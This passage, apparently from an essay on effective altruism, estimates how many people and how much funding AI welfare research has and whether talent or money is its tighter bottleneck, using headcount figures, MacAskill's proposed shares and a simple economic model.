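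Effective altruists have also debated whether AI welfare should get at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and funding. The percentage is meaningless until someone defines "talent". There were about 9,000 people who had pledged to give away part of their income, and 5% of them would be roughly 450. But many of those people are retired, or earn money to donate and have no intention of changing jobs. Taking only the 1,300 or so people estimated to work at effective altruist organisations gives a target of 65, and including others who do direct work raises it to about 110. AI welfare has an estimated 35 to 60 full-time people, so on the narrowest definition it is close to the target, while on the broadest it would have to grow about tenfold. (Some of those people have no connection with effective altruism, which would leave more places to fill.)

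MacAskill proposes that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside its established causes for now, rising to 30% or more. His percentages cover more subjects than the four fields, and they are shares of a whole movement that includes people working on global health and animal welfare. The four fields already have about 12% of the people working in either alignment or the four fields. If his percentages applied to that group, 15% would be 128 people, up from 106 now, and 30% would be about 257. The first increase is much smaller than readers might expect from the staffing ratios.

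### Whether people or money is scarcer

Longview Philanthropy called talent its top bottleneck in AI welfare while it was looking for donors to fund about $2.5 million of vetted proposals. At $150,000 to $250,000 per person per year, that money would have paid for 10 to 17 person-years of work, a lot for a field of 30 to 50 people. Some of it was for early-career researchers who wanted to move into the field and for a founder planning a new organisation, and their immediate shortage was money.

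Both shortages can be real. Longview may have had enough competent applicants but too few people able to lead a research group. Longview also spends money on finding more people. Future Impact Group, for example, uses grants to place fellows with leading researchers for three to twelve months and pays them a stipend. Funding these places supports some research immediately and may also produce a few more researchers.

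A standard economic model gives a rough test of whether people or money is scarcer in a field. It assumes that output is proportional to √(people × money), so one more person adds as much as a sum of money equal to the field's current budget per person. For AI safety as a whole in 2025, that sum was about $515,000 ($566 million divided by 1,100 people), well above the cost of employing someone, so people were scarcer. For AI welfare, it is $125,000 ($5 million divided by 40 people), less than the cost of employing someone, which suggests that money is scarcer.

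That second result is fragile, because another $5 million of spending by universities and AI companies would raise the budget per person to $250,000 and make people at least as scarce as money. The model also leaves out differences in ability, which may be what Longview had in mind. A strong candidate could reasonably take Longview's statement as a sign that funding would be available, and a donor could also reasonably have funded the $2.5 million of proposals.

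The balance between labour and money may already be shifting. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth depends on AI companies, and he considered labour more of a bottleneck than money in 2025. Once AI systems can fill a role, an organisation can buy as much of that labour as it can afford without recruiting. A donor who waited until then could get far more research for the same money, but would be too late to influence any treaty or company policy already settled.
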